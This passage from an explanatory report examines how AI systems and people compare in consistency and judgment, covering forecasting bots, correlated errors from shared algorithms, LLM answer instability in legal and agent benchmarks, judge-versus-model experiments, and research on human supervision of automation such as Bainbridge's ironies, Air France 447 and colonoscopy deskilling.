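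Bots have also done well against a wider field. In September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covered only four months.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, has changed his mind about why people forecast well. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that human forecasters often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An automated system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, a system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents. On this view, part of what looks like intuition is a way to save time that an automated system doesn't need.

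People seem to keep an advantage where important facts arrive late or never reach the system. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of seven teams that followed chatbots' instructions in a game where players earn points from the performances of real footballers they pick. After eight rounds, the chatbot teams averaged 499 points, close to the human average of 502 but about 75 below the average of the top 1,000 players. A former champion thought the models erred most often on injuries, rotation and club managers' choices, which determine whether a footballer plays.

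Automated forecasters also go out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites a test in which language models became less accurate as their training data aged. Their accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years. Giving the models access to newer documents reduced the decline but did not remove it.

None of these contests shows who is better at forecasting several years ahead, and they provide little evidence about questions such as how a new law would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, automated forecasters did significantly worse on questions that began with an "if" in tests about a year earlier. The same article reports that both human and automated forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve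 one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Some experts see these misses as one large error that shows up in many questions, because progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others.

### Errors that many decisions share

The harm from errors can depend on whether they happen together. Suppose that 1,000 loan officers each make one decision a day, each with an independent 1 percent chance of error. They will average 10 errors a day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. They will make 30 or more on fewer than one day in a million.

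Now suppose that all 1,000 decisions come from one shared rule, which makes no errors except under a condition that occurs on one day in 100. The average is still 10 errors a day, but there are none on 99 days and 1,000 on the other. A fleet of driverless cars would fail this way if they all stopped when a power cut turned off the traffic lights.

If the bank has a complaints office that can correct 20 errors a day, the office will deal with nearly all of the officers' errors within a day or so, but it would need 50 days to clear the errors from one failure of the shared rule. But 1,000 identical errors are easy to notice, and the bank may be able to repair the rule so that this failure never happens again, whereas scattered errors can continue for years.

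Real officers are not fully independent, because they share training, guidelines and news. If *n* people each have an error rate *p*, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the daily total is:

√(*n*·*p*·(1 − *p*)·[1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ])

With 1,000 officers, a correlation of only 0.01 increases the standard deviation from about 3 to more than 10. With the shared rule, the correlation is 1 and the standard deviation is almost 100. An organisation that replaces its officers with one rule may therefore make fewer errors on average but many more on its worst day. Using several rules would limit this risk if they fail under different conditions. Builders of forecasting bots use the same idea when they combine language models from different companies.

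### Two firms and one algorithm

A shared algorithm can also make decisions worse when conditions are stable. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

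A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. Each private ranking has a 40 percent chance of being correct and is otherwise in random order, while the algorithm's ranking has a 43 percent chance of being correct. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over whether the firm chooses first or second.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
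|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 61.00 | 60.58 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 62.20 | 60.75 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each expects 60.75, less than the 61 each would expect if both kept their own rankings.

The firm that chooses first does better with the algorithm, making a hire worth 71.5 on average instead of 70. The firm that chooses second does worse if both use it. Its hire is worth 50 on average, compared with 52 when each firm has its own private ranking, because it has to take the next candidate on a list that may already have ranked the first one wrongly, instead of using a separate ranking of the remaining candidates.

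Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people without it. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on the same list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

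The proof does not show how often this happens or how large the loss is. In the example, the loss is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm's chance of being correct rises from 43 to 44 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss is in other models.

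In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, overall welfare is the total quality of the people hired, so it doesn't count the harm to someone whom every firm rejects. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 20 percent of sound borrowers. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one sound borrower in 3,125. If the banks share a formula, they will all refuse the same one in five, and the baker with a score of 580 will get the same answer from every bank.

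## How consistent are current AI systems, and do they use discretion?

A credit formula gives the same file the same score every time because it does the same sums. Large language models may not be this consistent. If the bank asked one to read the baker's file and recommend whether to approve her loan, it might recommend approval on Monday and refusal on Tuesday, even though nobody had changed the file, the instructions or the model.

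*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found this kind of variation in legal decisions. The study used 500 questions based on real court cases, each giving the facts and both sides' arguments and asking which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes chose different winners when given an identical question several times, even at the setting that should make their answers least random. The questions were hard and the models date from 2024, but newer models can vary for the same reasons.

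### Why identical runs can differ

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a score for each token that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how the model chooses among them. At a high temperature it often picks tokens with lower scores, which makes its writing more varied. At zero it always picks the token with the highest score, so in theory the same question always produces the same answer.

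In practice the scores themselves can change slightly. Computers store each number with limited digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

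*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of rounding among the reasons models vary at temperature zero. Another is the number of requests a server handles at once. Companies process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers.

These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if "approve" and "refuse" have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which score is higher. Differences can also grow. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one changed word near the start of the model's reasoning may lead to a different decision at the end.

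A bank that ran its own copy of a model and fixed the order of every calculation could get the same answer every time it submitted the same file. The model would be consistent in the narrow sense, but changing one word of the instructions might still change the answer.

### Five attempts at every task

Rabanser and colleagues tested how much variation remains in AI agents that use tools such as web browsers and databases. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent might change a booking or issue a refund. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

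Each agent attempted every task five times. To measure how consistently it succeeded or failed, the researchers gave each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful attempts. This score equals 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25, where *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a success-or-failure result and 0.25 is the highest value that variance can reach.

| Successes in five attempts | Score |
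|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five therefore scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1. The researchers designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so a poor agent can score well. Princeton's results page *Claude 3 Haiku* shows that the model, one of the oldest in the test, succeeded in only 20.5 percent of its attempts at the airline tasks but had an average consistency score of 0.761.

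The score also doesn't measure whether an agent did the same thing each time. An agent that refunds the wrong amount on one attempt and cancels the wrong flight on the next has failed twice, so the two attempts count as consistent. With only five attempts, some agreement arises by chance, so an agent whose success on every task depended on a coin toss would average 0.2.

Even by this lenient measure, consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

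Accuracy rose steadily over the two years the models span, but a combined measure of reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. An average success rate can hide unreliability. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but will succeed in all five only about 33 percent of the time.

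Some of the variation had causes other than rounding. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but many newer models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, don't let users change it. These models ran at their normal settings, which may include deliberate randomness. On GAIA, agents also use the live internet, where pages can change between attempts. Users of these systems will face the same variation, but the study can't show how much of it engineers could remove.

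### New wording and stated confidence

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways without changing its meaning, so "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". They divided each agent's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the originals. Most agents performed well when a tool failed or a database returned its fields in a different order, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. The newest models were modestly better.

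Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slightly different reading of the request often leads to the same action. On GAIA, a different reading can lead the agent to run a different search, and each later step builds on what that search finds. The measure may miss some of the effect because it compares averages. An agent that solved the same number of tasks with each wording, but not the same tasks, would get a perfect score on this measure.

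After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether the ratings matched the success rate, for example whether agents succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks they rated 80. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, did better on this than older ones. The researchers also checked whether agents gave higher ratings to their successes than to their failures. This ability had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

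An agent's confidence can match its overall accuracy without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right about 70 percent of loan files and reports 70 percent confidence in every one, the bank can't use that confidence to choose which files a person should check.

### A war-crimes appeal

An agent that applies an airline's refund policy differently on each attempt is unreliable. Variation may be more justified in law, because a legal standard leaves judges some freedom to decide what matters. Several experiments have given judges and language models the same cases to see how each uses that freedom.

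In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 32 US federal judges to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge spent 55 minutes on the case, in which the defendant's lawyers and the prosecution disagreed about one easily understandable point of law. The researchers randomly varied a weak precedent, an earlier decision that judges would normally consider but did not have to follow, and legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic.

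The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the conviction, but the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have more influence than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal or policy points, but not the defendant's character.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the precedent. If about 16 judges saw each version of the precedent and half of all judges would uphold the conviction anyway, chance would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The gap between the defendants is harder to explain by chance.

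In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same case as the judges and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students in the same experiment had also followed the precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist, meaning that it followed the legal materials and disregarded everything else.

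### A car accident in another state

*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) reports a later experiment that directly compared a rule with a standard. Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges which state's law should apply to a fictitious car accident. Half the judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. The others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where the standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.

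Suppose two people from Nebraska collide in Kansas. Under the rule, a judge must apply Kansas law. Under the standard, the judge weighs the location of the accident against other connections, and the two people's shared home state is a strong reason to apply Nebraska law. The choice of law mattered because it could limit the damages. The researchers varied which state was the scene of the accident and which was the home state, and whether the judge was likely to sympathise with the injured person or the person being sued.

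The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. They showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic side. Klerman and Spamann registered their plans before they began, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards, and gave each judge 50 minutes. Even so, they describe their evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards as weak at best, although they had described it as stronger in a 2021 draft.

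Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every case, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models sometimes departed from the law, as the judges had.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment well before GPT-5 came out, so its training data may have included a discussion of the case and the correct answers. Federal judges also normally have clerks to research technical questions like this one, but in the experiment they worked alone under a time limit. GPT-5's advantage over actual courts may therefore be smaller than its advantage over the judges in the experiment.

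### Error or discretion?

Like Klerman and Spamann before them, Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error. But they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may depart from its most obvious reading on purpose. If so, the judges who "failed" under the South Dakota standard were doing what it allows, and GPT-5's perfect score shows only that it always chose the most obvious reading.

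The half of the experiment that used a rule is easier to interpret. The rule left the judges no choice about which state's law applied, yet some of them departed from it. Posner says the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School, 2026), a report on his April 2026 lecture about the experiment.

Some departures had a pattern, however. According to the 2021 draft, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a summary of the experiment, also reports some bias towards the injured person under both the rule and the standard. Random mistakes would have helped both sides about equally, so these judges may have shared a view that an injured person should be paid in full. In the error identity, this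 pattern counts as bias, not noise. The Wyoming rule did not allow judges to act on such a view, though some people would consider it fair.

The results under the standard are more ambiguous. Judges who were supposed to apply it tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, just as the Wyoming rule would have required. The standard lets judges consider where the accident happened, and they may have decided that this mattered most. Or they may have fallen back on a simpler rule they already knew. Judges with discretion are supposed to respond to the particulars of a case, and a judge who always chooses the law of the place of the accident isn't doing that.

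The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each judge decided one case once. A better test would give the same judges many versions of the case, repeating some versions and changing facts that the standard makes relevant, such as where the two people had met or where they insured their cars. If judges were using discretion well, their decisions would change with the relevant facts and stay the same when a version was repeated, which is the pattern that Weiss and Shanteau's proposed index of expertise looks for. If they were making mistakes, their decisions would vary whether or not the facts had changed.

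In the war-crimes case, the argument for discretion is weaker still. Spamann and Klöhn chose facts about the defendant that had no bearing on the legal question, and the judges didn't mention these facts in their reasons. When a judge leaves out an influence, perhaps without being aware of it, nobody can challenge it on appeal, as they could if the judge had openly said that the defendant deserved mercy.

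Posner is more sympathetic to the judges. He points out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He implies that judges learn something on the bench that makes them less rigid, which may be true. But skilled intuition requires feedback, and judges seldom find out whether a decision had good results. Court judges were also among the groups that performed poorly in Shanteau's review.

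These experiments also show little about whether a language model could use discretion if a court wanted it to. Under the South Dakota standard, the researchers had a correct answer in mind, and GPT-5 found it. A harder test would use a case where the relevant facts support different outcomes and experienced lawyers disagree. Posner doubts that models would handle such cases as judges do, because models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions. A model trained on the war-crimes judges' opinions would have learned that the precedent mattered and the defendant's character did not.

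### One insurance question in nine wordings

Judges have also begun to use language models to interpret individual words. American courts often give a disputed word its ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary English speaker would understand it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and described its answer as helpful, although the court decided the case on another point. He reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of writing and could therefore predict how people use words.

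*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which also circulated as *Not ready for the bench*, tested this idea with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers damage to a car's accessories, and the owner claims for a GPS device that broke in an accident. More than 1,300 people had judged these disputes in an earlier study, which collected about 30 judgments of each.

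The researchers asked 15 models about every dispute, using nine wordings of the question. In some, they asked whether the policy covered the owner, "yes or no" or "no or yes". In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the owner was covered, or was not covered. Two wordings offered the answers as options A and B, in different orders. The facts were the same each time, so a model that understood the question should have reached the same decision in all nine cases.

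Models gave the same answer to all nine wordings of a dispute in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, did so in 5 of its 138 disputes. It gave its most common answer about 82 percent of the time, so it was not answering at random. But in the other 133 disputes, at least one of the nine wordings produced the opposite result. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could try different wordings and show the court only the answer it liked.

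A few of the wordings were convoluted, and the researchers accept that people would struggle with a question such as whether they disagree that someone is not covered. Even after they removed the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases. The researchers didn't test whether people's answers also shift with the wording, so the study can't show that models are more sensitive to wording than people are.

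The models' answers were also a poor guide to what people think. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer in at least 92 percent of the disputes, and three of those six did so in every dispute, so their answers were very consistent but almost useless for predicting people's judgments. GPT-4 did best. A threshold fitted to its probabilities matched the majority of people in 83 percent of disputes, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered".

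In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

### How a model can be both steady and fragile

The two experiments changed different things, which helps reconcile GPT-5's perfect record with GPT-4's shifting answers. Posner and Saran changed legally irrelevant facts, such as how sympathetic a party was. Purushothama and colleagues kept all the facts and changed the question. A model can ignore how sympathetic a defendant is and still change its answer when the question includes the word "not".

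The questions also differed in how clear their answers were. Suppose a model subtracts its score for "no" from its score for "yes" and turns the gap *x* into a probability of "yes" with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Suppose also that rewording the question lowers the gap by 1. If the gap was 6, the probability falls from 99.8 percent to 99.3 and the answer stays the same. If the gap was 0.5, the probability falls from 62 percent to 38 and the answer changes. A model applying a clear legal rule will usually have a large gap, while one deciding whether a trampoline counts as landscaping may well have a small one.

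The models also differed. Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models trained on large amounts of text with little further training, because Newsom's argument depends on that text. They also read each answer from the first token, so the models could not reason before answering. GPT-5 is much newer and can reason first, so it might do far better on the nine wordings. But Rabanser and colleagues found that some recent models still lose accuracy when someone rewords a task, so a court would have to test whether GPT-5 does better.

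Even better models could hide disagreement about what a word means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. If a park bans vehicles, ordinary people may disagree about whether the ban covers an ambulance. A model that answered "yes" every time, however the question was worded, would be perfectly consistent, but the judge would not learn from it that people disagree.

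*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 bar-exam answers. All 29 agreed, by the study's measure, where the grading rules were explicit. Where the rules did not specify what to do, the examiners split two to one over whether an answer that left out the decisive legal citation should lose marks within its grade band or move to a lower band. The regulation allowed both readings.

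Of the 26 models, 22 followed the majority's reading or came close to it, and none consistently gave the minority's grades. If the models had divided like the examiners, about 17 would have followed the majority. There were only three examiners, so the majority was two people, and another panel might have split the other way. If an exam board chose a model because it agreed with most of its examiners, grading would become more consistent, but the board would also be settling a disputed point of interpretation without anyone having argued about it.

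On other questions the models disagree sharply, and two models that are each almost perfectly consistent can give opposite advice. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which five AI systems advised someone who could break a contract for a more profitable offer and still fully compensate the other party. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 percent of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent.

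The bank could face the same problem with the baker. Its two officers disagree openly about whether her hospital stay excuses the missed payments. If the bank replaces them with a language model, the model may treat every note like hers the same way, and the bank may not notice that a different model would have treated them all the opposite way. It could check for this cheaply by giving a sample of files to several models, in several wordings, and having its officers discuss the files where the answers differ.

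## What happens to people who supervise automation?

A bank that hands its loan decisions to a formula or a language model will probably keep an officer to check them. The system would treat every file the same way, which gives consistency, and the officer would add judgment by stepping in for someone like the baker. This assumes that the officer will spot exceptions as well after years of watching the system as officers did when they decided every case themselves. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have doubted that assumption for more than forty years.

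### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about the people who control industrial processes. Designers often saw these operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators are left with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

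Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over when something is wrong and controlling the plant takes more skill than usual.

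Supervisors' knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which is close to Kahneman and Klein's condition that intuition needs practice with feedback. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

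The same could happen at the bank. Suppose an officer used to decide 1,000 applications a year and now decides only the 20 strangest. The officer would need 50 years to decide as many applications as they used to decide in one year. They would also rarely see ordinary applications, which would make it harder to recognise an exception.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before developing that understanding.

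According to experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

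Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to a supervisor who never gets tired or forgets anything. A company installs a computer because it makes a decision better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check the decision. If the computer weighs more factors in less time, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and has no good reason to trust that impression over the computer's answer. A loan officer who reviews the decisions of a model with four hundred inputs is in the same position unless the officer has information the model lacks, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County sometimes had.

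Her paper is mostly an argument, with short references to other people's experiments. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument and argues that human variability is an asset, because few procedures or automated systems would work without it. The useful kind of variability is a response to something in the situation, which distinguishes it from noise.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

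*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives two examples of how partnerships between people and machines fail. After a navigation system failed on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, use "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting useful automation. They also blame designers and managers for "abuse", which is automating a task without considering how it will affect the people involved. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, much like the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described.

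One form of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it adequately. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Suppose the bank's formula wrongly approves 50 applicants, and an officer who reads a file carefully catches 80 percent of such mistakes. If the officer reads every file carefully, 10 mistakes remain. If the officer comes to trust the formula and reads only one in four, 40 remain, although the bank still has a person checking its decisions.

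Disuse of automation often begins with false alarms. Suppose a dangerous fault develops on one day in 1,000, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds on 1 percent of ordinary days. There will be about ten false alarms for every real one. Operators who ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but ignoring the one real alarm may lead to disaster.

Lee and See argue that people should trust automation as much as its abilities justify, which they call calibration. Trust should also change when the system's reliability changes, and be specific to particular functions and conditions. An officer might rightly trust the formula on most bakeries but not on those in a street that has just closed for tram works.

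Calibration is hard with a very reliable system because its supervisor sees few failures. If a formula makes one serious mistake in 1,000 cases, an officer who has checked 500 cases has a 61 percent chance of having seen no serious mistakes. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation among the things that affect how well people monitor it. The consistency the bank wanted from the formula may therefore make its officers less attentive.

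### The lumberjack effect

Researchers have tested whether more automation makes failures worse. They call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that most of them had worked on. It covered 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system that recommends an action, for example, is more automated than one that only analyses information.

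The table shows the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each result. A value of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Studies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person takes over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
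| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but also to make people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. These are correlations between ranks, so they do not show how large the gains and losses were. A consistent delay of one second would count as much as a consistent delay of one minute.

The trade-off was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only supplied information with systems that also helped to choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure seems to come from only two experiments. This suggests that people who still choose the action themselves cope better when the automation fails. A bank could have its system organise each file and leave the decision to its officers, though this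 would bring back some of their noise.

Whether to accept the trade-off depends on how often the system fails. If automating a decision saves $100 on every ordinary day but adds $20,000 to the cost of a failure, automation saves money overall only if the system fails on fewer than about one day in 200.

Most of the participants in these studies were students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews became more aware of the situation as automation increased, and the researchers found no effect of automation on how the crews handled failures.

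Wickens and colleagues reply that more help unsurprisingly did no harm in this experiment, because a valve in the plant broke while the computerised procedures that helped the crews kept working. They also object that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, when it should have measured whether they knew what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch when automation was higher. These are fair criticisms of the experiment, but they aren't evidence that experienced crews suffer the effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that research on partly automated cars has also produced mixed findings about drivers' workload and attention.

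### Air France flight 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, and two copilots were in charge. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructed what happened next in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

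At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched to a mode with weaker protection against dangerous manoeuvres.

The copilots saw false speeds and a series of messages, and heard brief stall warnings. They had to infer from these that the instruments were wrong and that the aircraft had been flying normally, and then remember the procedure for unreliable airspeed. One said "we've lost the speeds", but they never connected this with the procedure. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

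At 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded again, continuously, for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot increased thrust and kept pulling up. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out that the pilots never mentioned the stall warning.

When the captain returned, the nose was up, the engines were near full power and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid, even though the stall had got worse. About half a minute later the copilot correctly lowered the nose, which made the speeds valid again and restarted the warning. The crew could easily have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the problem. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot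 disconnected, and everyone on board died.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The automation handed over control without notice, in conditions it could not handle, to people who had no time to work out what was happening. The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in six months but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, which are the parts of a flight when airline pilots most often fly by hand. The pilots did not lack training altogether, though. All three had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, but they failed to recognise the situation when it occurred.

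Faulty equipment also contributed. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France knew the probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. The same false speeds and misleading warning might also have confused pilots who had flown by hand all night. We also can't tell from one crash how often crews handle such failures successfully.

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

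During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when doctors who had become used to this help worked without it.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after that point, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

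Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The trial randomly assigned days to have AI or not only in the later period, so other changes between the two periods could have affected this comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to accept more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have worked faster. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how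 long the doctors spent searching, and did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred.

The results with AI also give some reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent without AI in the earlier period. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so a higher rate would be expected. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less careful both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because their doctors had already become worse at working without it.

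Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. This may partly be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no clear sign in this study that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time alone could not explain the result, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, they were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors also did nearly half of the later examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice.

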